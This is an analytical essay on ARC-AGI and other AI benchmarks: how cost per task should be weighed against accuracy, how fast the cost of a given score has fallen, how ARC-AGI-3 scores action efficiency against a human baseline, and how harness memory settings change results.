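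Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is broader than an abstract reasoning benchmark and more relevant to general usefulness. In August 2026 it combined nine evaluations covering reasoning, professional work, tool use, coding, science and general knowledge. Green Flag Digital reports leading scores of 63 for Claude Opus 5, 62 for Fable 5, and 61 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6.

These scores are so close that price could easily be the deciding factor. Opus 5 scored one point higher than Fable 5, and its tokens cost half as much at list price. Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score and cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol. If both models used the same number of tokens, Grok would have cost between a fifth and two-fifths as much as Sol.

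Token prices don't reliably show what a model costs per task. Despite Opus 5's lower token prices, ARC Prize found it slightly more expensive on the grid puzzles than the previous leaders. Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task are better evidence. They show that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score on the index for less than half the cost.

### Cost beside accuracy, or the best score at any price

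*AI Agents That Matter* argues that evaluations of AI agents must control for cost. If a ranking ignores cost, a developer can climb it without any new idea by sampling more answers. Someone who copies the winning method may be paying for extra samples that would have improved a simpler system just as much. On HumanEval, costs varied so widely between approaches that showing the full range required a separate chart.

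*Cost-of-Pass* compares the cost of getting a correct answer from different models and from a hired human expert, and measures how much each new model lowers the minimum. It finds that small models contribute most on basic tasks, while reasoning models are essential for complex ones. Common techniques for spending more at answer time typically raised the cost of a correct solution, and better models helped more. Poetiq's loop likewise raised Gemini 3 Pro's cost per solved task from $2.61 to $55.56.

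That finding does not prove that the extra spending was wasteful. A method that attempts harder tasks will almost always raise the average cost of a solution, because the easy tasks were already solved cheaply. Whether the extra spending was too much depends on whether each additional solution is worth its cost, which was about $127 for Poetiq compared with Gemini 3 Pro alone.

If V is large enough, the net-value rule ranks systems in the same order as accuracy alone, which is the best argument for reporting the highest score at any price. A mathematician who wants one proof of a famous conjecture may not care whether it costs $100 or $100,000, and someone assessing what a well-funded group could do with AI needs to know the upper limit. An expensive result can also show that something is possible. When o3-preview scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, it was too expensive to be useful as a product, but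 it showed that a system based on a language model could do the puzzles.

Expensive results may also be an early sign of what cheaper systems will do. In December 2025, ARC Prize expected that AI companies would eventually build general refinement methods like Poetiq's into their own models. A month later, GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort came within about a point of Poetiq's 54% at a sixteenth of the cost, though it is unclear whether OpenAI used a similar method.

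No test can measure accuracy at "any price", because every test stops at some level of spending. OpenAI's larger o3-preview run used 1,024 samples per task, and nobody knows what it would have scored with 10,000. A score without a cost therefore shows only what a system did on an unknown budget, not its upper limit. If the cost is published, readers can still rank systems by accuracy alone or use a rule that includes cost.

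Chollet takes a similar view of companies' model settings, which can also reverse a ranking. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts that companies may use different general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". To judge close comparisons at the top of the leaderboard, readers would also need error bars and task-by-task results on the hidden sets. ARC Prize can't publish the hidden tasks, but it could publish how many of them each pair of systems disagreed on.

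## How far the cost of a given score has fallen

Any ranking that counts cost goes out of date quickly, because the cheapest way to reach a given score keeps changing. A score near 90% on ARC-AGI-1 cost thousands of dollars per task in December 2024 and two cents per task by the end of July 2026.

### ARC-AGI-1 near 90%

Four results from ARC Prize's leaderboard mark the fall:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
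|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | About $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, extra-high effort | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, max effort | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The semi-private set has only 100 tasks, so the differences between these scores could be chance, and it is fair to treat the scores as equal. ARC Prize put the improvement at about 390-fold in one year when it announced the GPT-5.2 Pro result, in a post that Willison quotes.

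The 390-fold figure depends on a disputed estimate of what o3-preview cost. At the ordinary o3's price, the fall would have been 39-fold. A bigger problem is that the comparison starts from an unusually expensive run. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches, attribute the fall largely to less parallel computing at answer time. The smaller o3-preview run supports this. With 6 samples instead of 1,024, the model scored 75.7% for about $27 per task, at the price assumed in the 390-fold figure. GPT-5.2 Pro did improve on that run, scoring 15 points more for less than half the cost. But most of the 390-fold fall came from dropping a 170-fold increase in sampling that had added only 12 points.

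The smaller run is therefore a better starting point for a trend. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 84% at low effort and 89% at max effort, and even the max setting cost only $0.02. The cost of reaching 76% fell at least 1,300-fold in 19 months, or about 90-fold per year. Starting from the larger run gives a 228,000-fold fall, or more than 2,000-fold per year.

### ARC-AGI-2 above 50%

ARC-AGI-2 has a shorter history at this level, but its prices are undisputed. Poetiq's refinement loop passed 50% in December 2025, scoring 54% at about $30 per task. Within weeks, GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort reached 52.9% for $1.90. ARC Prize later measured the 31 July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash at 61.4% for $0.04. The model also scored 56% at high effort.

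The cost fell 750-fold from Poetiq to DeepSeek, but Poetiq's loop called its model many times per puzzle, much as o3-preview drew many samples. From GPT-5.2 to DeepSeek, the cost fell 48-fold in under eight months.

Vahdati and colleagues list Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% for $13.62 per task in February 2026. By August, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the same score for $0.25, a 54-fold fall. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, improved even faster. In February, Imbue set what it called a record for such models, 34% on the public tasks, by running Kimi K2.5 in a loop at $2.67 per task. Five months later, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash scored nearly twice as high on the semi-private tasks at about 1/67 of the cost.

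Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter essay, that by July the cost charts for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 looked the same. This weakens an argument that Vahdati and colleagues made in February. They observed that general models kept their scores near 85% on both benchmarks only by spending $7 to $14 per task, while the best contest entries, on small budgets, scored 16% to 24% on ARC-AGI-2. They suggested that the general models had progressed because of spending on computation rather than an ability to combine rules. Half a year later the same score of 84.6% cost 25 cents per task, so heavy spending at answer time can't fully explain the progress, though heavy spending on training still could.

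### Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate

Epoch AI has also measured the fall in the cost of a given score on other tests. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, uses data from 2023 onwards on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, which do not include ARC-AGI. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, lists them as a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, FrontierMath, the science exam GPQA Diamond, Chess Puzzles and Epoch AI's own Mystery Game Puzzles. For each date and score level, Roodman identifies the cheapest model that could reach that score, counting both the number of tokens the model used and their price.

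The cost of a given score fell 47% per quarter on average, or 13-fold per year. The most striking example in the summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents per question in just under 18 months, or about 80-fold per year.

The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest when that score is new. It falls 66% per quarter (75-fold per year) when a model first reaches the score, but only 32% per quarter (4.7-fold per year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium. Another possible reason, based on the ARC-AGI results, is that the first system to reach a score may rely on heavy sampling, which a better model soon makes unnecessary.

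These two rates allow a fairer comparison with ARC-AGI than the 13-fold average does. If the decline slows steadily from 66% to 32% per quarter over two years, the cost of a new score level falls about 12-fold in its first seven and a half months and 170-fold in its first 19:

| Score level | Period | Fall at Epoch AI's rates | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 76% | 19 months | 170-fold | At least 1,300-fold, or 130-fold at the ordinary o3's price |
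| ARC-AGI-2, above 50% | 7½ months | 12-fold | 48-fold, starting from GPT-5.2 |

Whether the cost of a given score fell unusually fast on ARC-AGI-1 depends on how much o3-preview actually cost. The cost seems to have fallen unusually fast on ARC-AGI-2, although the evidence comes from two systems over a short period.

Epoch AI's estimate also assumes that buyers always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. According to Pplware, the study warns that real users don't do this and so save less. The study also acknowledges that developers may have trained models specifically for the tests.

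An earlier estimate is somewhat lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined Epoch AI's records of token use with archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025. For each benchmark, they fitted the equation

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time

The middle term holds the score constant, so c measures how fast the cost of a given score changes. If c is −2 per year, for example, the cost falls by a factor of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, each year. For models on the Pareto frontier, the estimated fall in cost was 5- to 10-fold per year. Costs fell much faster at high scores. On GPQA Diamond, they fell 31-fold per year in the top score band and 1.7-fold in the bottom one.

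Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had stayed level or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. The same pattern appears among the top models on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per task in December 2025, while Claude Fable 5 cost $5.45 in August 2026 and scored far higher.

### Where the savings came from

Better hardware explains only a small part of the fall in cost. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. If nothing else had changed, a task that cost $1.00 would cost 67 cents a year later.

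Gundlach and colleagues estimated the contribution of better algorithms by looking only at open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold per year.

This threefold figure is what remains after the other adjustments, so it includes every way of getting the same score with less computing. Developers can train a smaller model to match an older, larger one by using the larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. They can also design the network so that only part of it processes each token. Training aimed at a particular benchmark would count too, since it lets a model reach the score with fewer operations. The estimate therefore can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of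 smaller models or practice on the test's format.

Price cuts also account for some of the fall. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, according to the newsletter article *reasoning for a tenth of a cent*, which immediately cut the cost of every score the model had achieved to a fifth. Gundlach and colleagues saw signs of such pricing effects in their data. Closed models became cheaper slightly faster than open ones, and their prices dropped suddenly in the middle band of GPQA Diamond scores, where open models had no such drop.

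By a rough calculation, better chips and algorithms explain only a small part of the fall in cost on ARC-AGI-2. The cost fell by a factor of 48 in the seven and a half months between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Over that period, better chips would have cut it by a factor of about 1.3 at Epoch AI's rate, and better algorithms by a factor of 2 at the threefold rate, for a combined factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of 18 has to come from lower profit margins, unusually fast progress in small models, and training on puzzles like those in the benchmark.

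Nobody outside the companies can divide up that remainder. mvakde, a developer of small puzzle-solving models, argues that language models' gains on ARC-AGI now come mainly from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and probably depend on how many synthetic puzzles the companies use. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde points out that models without this stage still score in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. But post-training also teaches a model to reason at length, so comparing models with and without it can't show how much the synthetic puzzles contributed.

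The cost of a given score on Epoch AI's two game benchmarks fell only 7- to 10-fold per year, the slowest declines among the five tests. Developers have never seen the format of one of them, Mystery Game Puzzles. If general efficiency improvements explained the whole fall in costs, costs on ARC-AGI-2 should have fallen at a similar rate. This comparison is only suggestive, because the Epoch AI figures are averages over a longer period and older score levels.

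### The offline contest and its 2026 winners

ARC Prize's yearly contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, fixes the cost and lets the score vary. In a forum comment, mvakde, posting as evilmathkid, gives the limit as 12 hours on four L4 graphics cards with no internet access, so entrants need a model small enough to run on those cards. The limit comes to 48 card-hours, which ARC Prize values at $50, or 12 minutes of one card's time for each of the 240 tasks in the 2025 contest.

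The limit applies only to the test run. NVARC, which won in 2025 with 24.03%, trained its four-billion-parameter model on synthetic puzzles before that run. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles.

NVIDIA, whose researchers made up the NVARC team, said its model had outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. By December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored higher, at 31% and 37.6%, but they cost 4 and 11 times NVARC's 20 cents per task. The runner-up in the contest, the ARChitects, scored 16.53% with a model that fills in a grid over several rounds of revision.

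In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* argued that accuracy on these puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, but that reaching the same accuracy efficiently still required fundamental science and new ideas. By the end of the year, four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs came second. It is hard to tell from the scores whether the teams needed new ideas or only engineering. Their success in the same year suggests that they had something in common, perhaps stronger open models to start from.

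Chen and Simon Frieder developed the Fields Model system and have published a paper and the code. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's gains across the contest. Symbolic reasoning means working with explicit rules, for example by writing a program and checking it. Test-time adaptation includes the test-time training that NVARC used. It is not possible to tell from the winning score how much either contributed.

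The contest seems to give partial credit when a system solves some but not all of a task's test inputs, since on 120 tasks, 91.25% would be 109.5 tasks and NVARC's 24.03% would be 28.8. A score would then be slightly higher than the share of tasks solved completely.

### Small models trained from scratch

Some developers avoid pretrained language models altogether and train a small network on nothing but ARC puzzles:

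| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Computing for training and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% | Roughly $670 |
| mvakde's transformer | 44% | 7% | $0.67 |
| Cognizant's transformer | About 76% | About 17% | Just over 4 hours on one H100 |
| Eight Cognizant models combined | About 80% | About 22% | Not stated |

mvakde's earlier post, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, reported 27.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $2 and said this was 333 times cheaper than the Tiny Recursive Model, which implies the $670 figure. If that figure is right, the cost of a score near 45% fell about a thousandfold. This is cleaner evidence of better methods than the language model results, because the cost includes training and doesn't depend on any company's pricing.

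The model behind the 44% is a standard transformer, the type of network that language models use, and it trained for an hour and a half on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. It trained on the demonstration pairs of all the tasks together, including the tasks it had to solve, but not on the test outputs. The model represents each cell's position with a three-dimensional code and has a separate set of learned numbers for each task. Removing either feature cut the score to 24%.

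These results led mvakde to question the usual explanation for the Tiny Recursive Model's success, that it improves its answer in repeated rounds. A network without such rounds did equally well. mvakde also calls the model's advertised size of seven million weights misleading, because training also adjusts more than 100 million embedding weights, which work more like a lookup table.

mvakde predicted that a transformer of this kind could reach 65%. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one that went well past that, with 75 million weights. The researchers had set out to train a program that would score candidate grids and guide an evolutionary search. That worked less well than they had hoped, but the model they built to supply the candidates turned out to be good at the puzzles. It works as follows:

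1. The model receives a demonstration pair and a new input grid. Its vocabulary has only 14 tokens, ten for colours and four for structure, and each token carries its row, its column and the number of its grid.
2. It writes the output one cell at a time. In training, it learned to predict four tokens ahead instead of one, which raised the score from about 70% to 76%.
3. The system repeats this on recoloured, rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle, then reverses each change to get a candidate answer to the original.
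4. Simple checks discard candidates that break a pattern common to all the demonstrations, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the input and output grids.
5. The model rates the remaining candidates in several altered versions of the puzzle, and the system submits the two that it rates most likely.

A faster version took 17 minutes to train and answer, and scored 44%. The full model scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, far below its ARC-AGI-1 score, but small models have improved on that benchmark too. Faisal reports that one with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard. NVARC, with about 50 times as many weights, scored lower on the private tasks a year earlier.

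### Why these costs do not compare directly

The small models can appear to cost about as much per task as a general one. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, Cognizant's run cost about $10 including all the training, or 2.5 cents for each of the 400 public tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89% for 2 cents per task, but that figure excludes training.

Dividing the small models' cost by the number of tasks is also a problem, because they train on all the tasks at once. mvakde's 67 cents comes to 0.17 cents per task, but solving a single new puzzle would cost more than that. When mvakde trained the model on each task separately, the score dropped to 20%, matching CompressARC, which always trains on one task at a time. A general model costs about the same per puzzle whether it is given one or 400.

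The test sets also differ. ARC Prize scored DeepSeek on the semi-private tasks, while the ARC-AGI-1 scores for mvakde's and Cognizant's models come from the public tasks. In ARC Prize's tests, o3-preview's smaller run scored seven points higher on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones. The public answers are online, so a language model's training data could have included them. A network trained from scratch on a chosen set of puzzles can't have learned the answers that way, but its developer can still compare dozens of designs on the same 400 public tasks and keep the one that happens to fit those tasks best.

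Critics accused mvakde of training on the test, partly because the earlier model had also learned from the test inputs. mvakde replied that every solver sees those inputs and that only the outputs are secret. The newer model does not train on the test inputs, and adding them to its training leaves its score about the same. mvakde accepted the objection about cost per task, and now reports total compute and compares the model only with systems that train in a similar way. mvakde wants ARC Prize to plot such systems on a separate chart from the language models.

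## Interactive tests that count actions

In a grid puzzle, every solver gets the same few demonstrations, and the cost depends on how much computing it does with them. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the solver has to make moves to gather evidence, and those moves count against its score. The leaderboard still shows the money spent, but separately from the score.

### A game from the solver's side

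At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move. *ARC-AGI-3* lists the possible moves as five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, and each game allows some of them. The player knows which moves are legal but not what they do. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

People see the grid on a screen. According to OpenAI, a model gets only a text version and the current level number. The prompt ARC Prize used at launch began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise explained only how replies work.

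In the public game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that a pattern in the top-left corner is the target, and that turning the container the right way before each dip will reproduce it. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished all six levels, and two never got past the second.

The first level of each game is an easy introduction that random moves sometimes complete. The developers checked that a million random moves would not complete any later level. Later levels build on the first. In the first level of ar25, the player learns that objects move as mirror images of each other, and in the second, the player can also move the mirror line. The public games have six to ten levels.

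### From moves to a score

The foundation calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level a model completes,

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 1.15

The human figure is the median number of moves among first-time players who completed that level. In ARC Prize's examples, this figure is 10 moves. A model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Official runs have a cut-off at five times the human figure, so the last case can't occur in them, and the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. An unfinished level scores zero.

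Each level's weight is its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. If S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>n</sub> are the scores on a game's n levels, then

game score = (1 × S<sub>1</sub> + 2 × S<sub>2</sub> + … + n × S<sub>n</sub>) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

The final score is the average over all games. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human moves | AI moves | Level score | Level score × weight |
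|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 115% (156% without the maximum) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.95 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 39.7%. A second limit applies to the whole game, so a model that completes only the first four levels can't score more than 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays them.

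The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115% as the highest level score, so the formula is probably a mistake.

Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from dominating the score. In the game vc33, the first level takes fewer than five moves and the sixth takes about 50, so if the levels were scored together, a few wasted moves on the sixth would outweigh everything a player did on the first.

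Early models scored so low because later levels carry much more weight. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of a seven-level game, ka59, in 37 moves and scored 2.04% for the game. The first level carries one twenty-eighth of the weight, so even a perfect result on it would have earned only 3.6%. A score of 2.04% means the human figure for that level was about 28 moves.

### Why thinking between moves is free

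The number of moves measures how much experience a player used to learn the game, and experience is one of the terms in Chollet's definition of intelligence. A grid puzzle provides a fixed amount of experience, but in a game the player decides how much to gather. A player who understands what a key does after pressing it twice has used less experience than one who presses it 50 times.

Counting moves also penalises trial and error. StochasticGoose, the Tufa Labs program that won a preview contest in mid-2025, used a small neural network to predict which moves would change the picture and then tried those. It scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels. The runner-up built a map of every state it had reached. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as searches that relied on finding a winning combination by chance.

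Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count as moves. A model can spend an hour simulating the game before it presses a key, and that work shows up only in the cost. With ARC Prize's own software, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at max effort, so extra reasoning can replace experience. But the score doesn't rise steadily with effort, since the same model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off.

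The number of moves covers data and risk, because each move reveals one more state of the game and may lose a life. *ARC-AGI-3* presents it as a single measure of data, time, computing and risk, but it leaves out computing, since a model can do any amount between moves, and practice on similar games before the test.

### The record under the Standard harness

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal set-up, in which the model can carry notes from one turn to the next. The best scores under it rose as follows:

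| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The dates show when ARC Prize tested the models or published the results. Faisal reports the December figures, which also include 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's *Results* lists much higher scores for these models, such as 97.72% for Fable 5.2, because it includes runs with other harnesses.

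The earliest scores are too small to rank models. The Decoder reported at launch that Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. *ARC-AGI-3*, dated four weeks later, puts Opus ahead with 0.50% to Gemini's 0.40%. ARC Prize had made its scoring more lenient in between, but that can't be the only difference between the two lists, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%.

The rise to 1.5% in June may also be partly due to a change in the prompt. ARC Prize tested the older models with its previous prompt, but tested Opus 4.8 with a new standard prompt that invited models to carry notes forward.

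The later gains are too large for such explanations. The best score rose 20-fold between the start of June and 24 July, when Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. Earlier in July, Alberto extrapolated the trend and expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year. That was slightly too optimistic for the Standard harness, where the best score in December was still a fifth below the maximum.

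Purpose-built systems improved over the same period. Tufa Labs won the preview contest with a score of 12.58% and the 2026 competition with 72.56%. The two scores come from different games, and the preview used only three hidden games.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why the scores were so low, the ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 replays of the two models on the public games. Its staff wrote down a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

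The most frequent failure was that a model identified a move's effect but not its purpose. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the target, and it scored zero. In another game, cn04, it had found by move 23 that it had to rotate a shape and then place it, but it then tried to make whole shapes overlap instead.

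Models also mistook the games for existing ones. Their reasoning mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout and used its moves to test rules that ls20 doesn't have. The foundation designs its games not to resemble existing ones, so a model that reasons from a superficial likeness will usually be wrong.

In the third kind of failure, a model completed a level despite misinterpreting its rules. Opus played ka59 as if a click teleported its character, which was enough to complete the first level. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them.

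Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. On ar25, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect and then went back to guessing that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. The aggregate scores, both below half a percent, don't show this difference.

Opus recognised the mirrored movement in ar25 by its fourth move but was slow to use this rule. It completed the first level, yet its score for the game was 0.15%. Since the game has eight levels, that score implies that Opus took more than four times as many moves as the median player on the level it completed.

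ARC Prize published no counts, so the analysis is better evidence that these failures happened than of how common each was. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official runs, so the foundation studied the model in a separate mode that asked for more explanation. OpenAI later found that the harness was discarding its models' private reasoning after every move, which may have caused some of the forgetfulness.

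### GPT-6 Astra and the median player

Four months later, GPT-6 Astra's notes showed the opposite of GPT-5.5's indecision. ARC Prize found that the model had invented a shorthand for each game. A note such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn, the player's position, what it was carrying and the direction it faced. Other notes listed the exact order in which to extend and retract parts of a mechanism.

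Astra made fewer moves than the median player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from a run at max effort that used a harness with OpenAI's own memory features, not the Standard harness.

The foundation found that recent models mostly either fail to understand a game or, once they do, play it about as efficiently as people. If so, the remaining gap under the Standard harness comes mainly from levels that models don't complete. Before launch, the foundation had expected that a model might eventually complete the games but would still need far more exploration than people.

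The human median covers only players who completed the level, so Astra beat the typical successful player, which is harder than beating the typical participant. But the participants had little reason to save moves. ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they completed, however many moves they made, and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. Under those conditions, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking it through. Models have no such time limit, and the scoring rules don't count their thinking. The models aren't told how they will be scored either, so neither side was deliberately saving moves. Astra clearly used less experience than people did, but it is unknown whether people could have managed with less if they had been paid to.

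Besides the median, *ARC-AGI-3* tracks the fewest moves any first-time player made on each level and an estimate of the fewest possible for someone who already knows the game. The difference between the two is roughly the number of extra moves a very good player needs to explore the game. Comparing Astra with the best first-time players would be a stricter test than comparing it with the median.

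### The squared penalty

Critics objected at launch that squaring made models look worse than they were. The foundation used squaring because, without it, a model that took twice as many moves as a person would get half the credit, which the foundation thought was too generous.

Squaring can't explain the scores below 1%. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the median number of actions, so a completed level scores at least 4% with squaring and at least 20% without it. Removing the square could therefore raise a score at most fivefold, and GPT-5.5's 0.43% would have become no more than 2.2%.

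Squaring could matter much more for scores in the middle of the range. Opus 5's score of 30.2% would be 55% without squaring if the model had completed every level at the same efficiency. That is the upper limit, and the actual unsquared score is probably much closer to 30%, since the foundation found that recent models tend to play a game well or not understand it at all.

The rule that stops a model after too many moves may lower scores more than the squaring does. A model has to complete each level to reach the next, so one that gets stuck on the second of five levels can't attempt the other three, which carry 80% of the weight. A slow starter therefore gets almost nothing, even if it would have played the later levels well. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the rule's effect negligible because a level that took more than five times the median would score under 4% anyway, but that accounts only for the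 score on the level where the model was stopped.

### Who the human baseline represents

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and a model could score at most 100% on a level. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum to 115% on 14 April 2026.

ARC Prize gave two reasons. In at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could rule out the shortest route, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. The old maximum also meant that someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%. ARC Prize put the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

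On the hardest levels, the new baseline is often the same as the old one. When the number of players is even, the foundation takes the slower of the middle two as the median. If only two or three people completed a level, the median is therefore the second-best player, as in the old baseline. Five of the 25 public games had only two or three finishers, so the change probably made no difference on their last levels, which count the most.

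The median also leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%", but the 100% means that at least two people completed each game, while the 0.26% is an efficiency score. OpenAI used the official gameplay logs to put people on the same scale as the models and estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. This estimate is plausible, since people finished only 42% of their plays of those games, and it contradicts Alberto's statement that people reliably score above 90%.

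The launch claim overstated the gap between people and models, though 48% against less than 1% is still a large one. The correction matters more for later results, such as GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September, which is well below a human score of 100% but above the average tester's 48%. Astra's score came from the semi-private games, which are harder for people too, and nobody has published an average human score for those games.

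In a forum post, momom2 accused the foundation of choosing a metric that guarantees high scores for people, penalizes anything below human level and can't measure anything above it, making it close to a yes-or-no test. By OpenAI's estimate, the average tester did not score highly, which counts against the first charge. Models scored 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7% during 2026, which suggests that the test gives more than a yes or a no.

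The complaint about performance above human level is correct. A model reaches the 115% maximum on a level by making about 7% fewer moves than the median player, so Astra gained nothing extra by using half as many. The maximum also allows a model to score 100% without matching or beating the median player on every level, contrary to what ARC Prize says. In a five-level game, a model that earned the maximum on the first four levels could take nearly 20% more moves than the median player on the last one and still score 100%. For systems near the top, the number of moves per level is now more informative than the score.

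## How the software around a model changes its score and cost

GPT-6 Astra's two best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 62.7% and 99.9%. Both runs used the same 55 semi-private games, and only the harness and reasoning effort differed. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $342 per game compared with $475.

### What a model remembers between moves

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one request to the next, so at every move the harness has to supply whatever game history the model is meant to use. That can include the earlier grids and moves, the model's replies, and the hidden reasoning that led to those replies.

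The Standard harness drops the model's hidden reasoning between turns and carries forward only the notes the model writes. If a model works out in its hidden reasoning that one key rotates a container, but replies with only its next move, it has to work that out again on the following turn.

The Provider Adapter harness instead uses the memory features that a company built for its own models. For Astra, these features preserve hidden reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. They also compact long conversations by replacing older material with a summary.

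Long games need a method like this because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In July 2026, OpenAI found that the official harness dropped the oldest messages whenever a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit within that limit. A model is allowed up to 150 moves on a level that takes the median person 30. A model that used most of those moves would therefore lose its record of the early ones, which usually reveal what each key does.

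### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's researchers, because the model had solved a long-standing math problem and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. They looked at its attempts and saw it dwelling on each move and making little progress. They then reran the 25 public games through OpenAI's own API with two settings on, retained reasoning and compaction.

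The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It reasoned less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

The 38.3% came from both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A sixth of the output doesn't mean a sixth of the cost, because the cost also includes rereading the game's history at every move.

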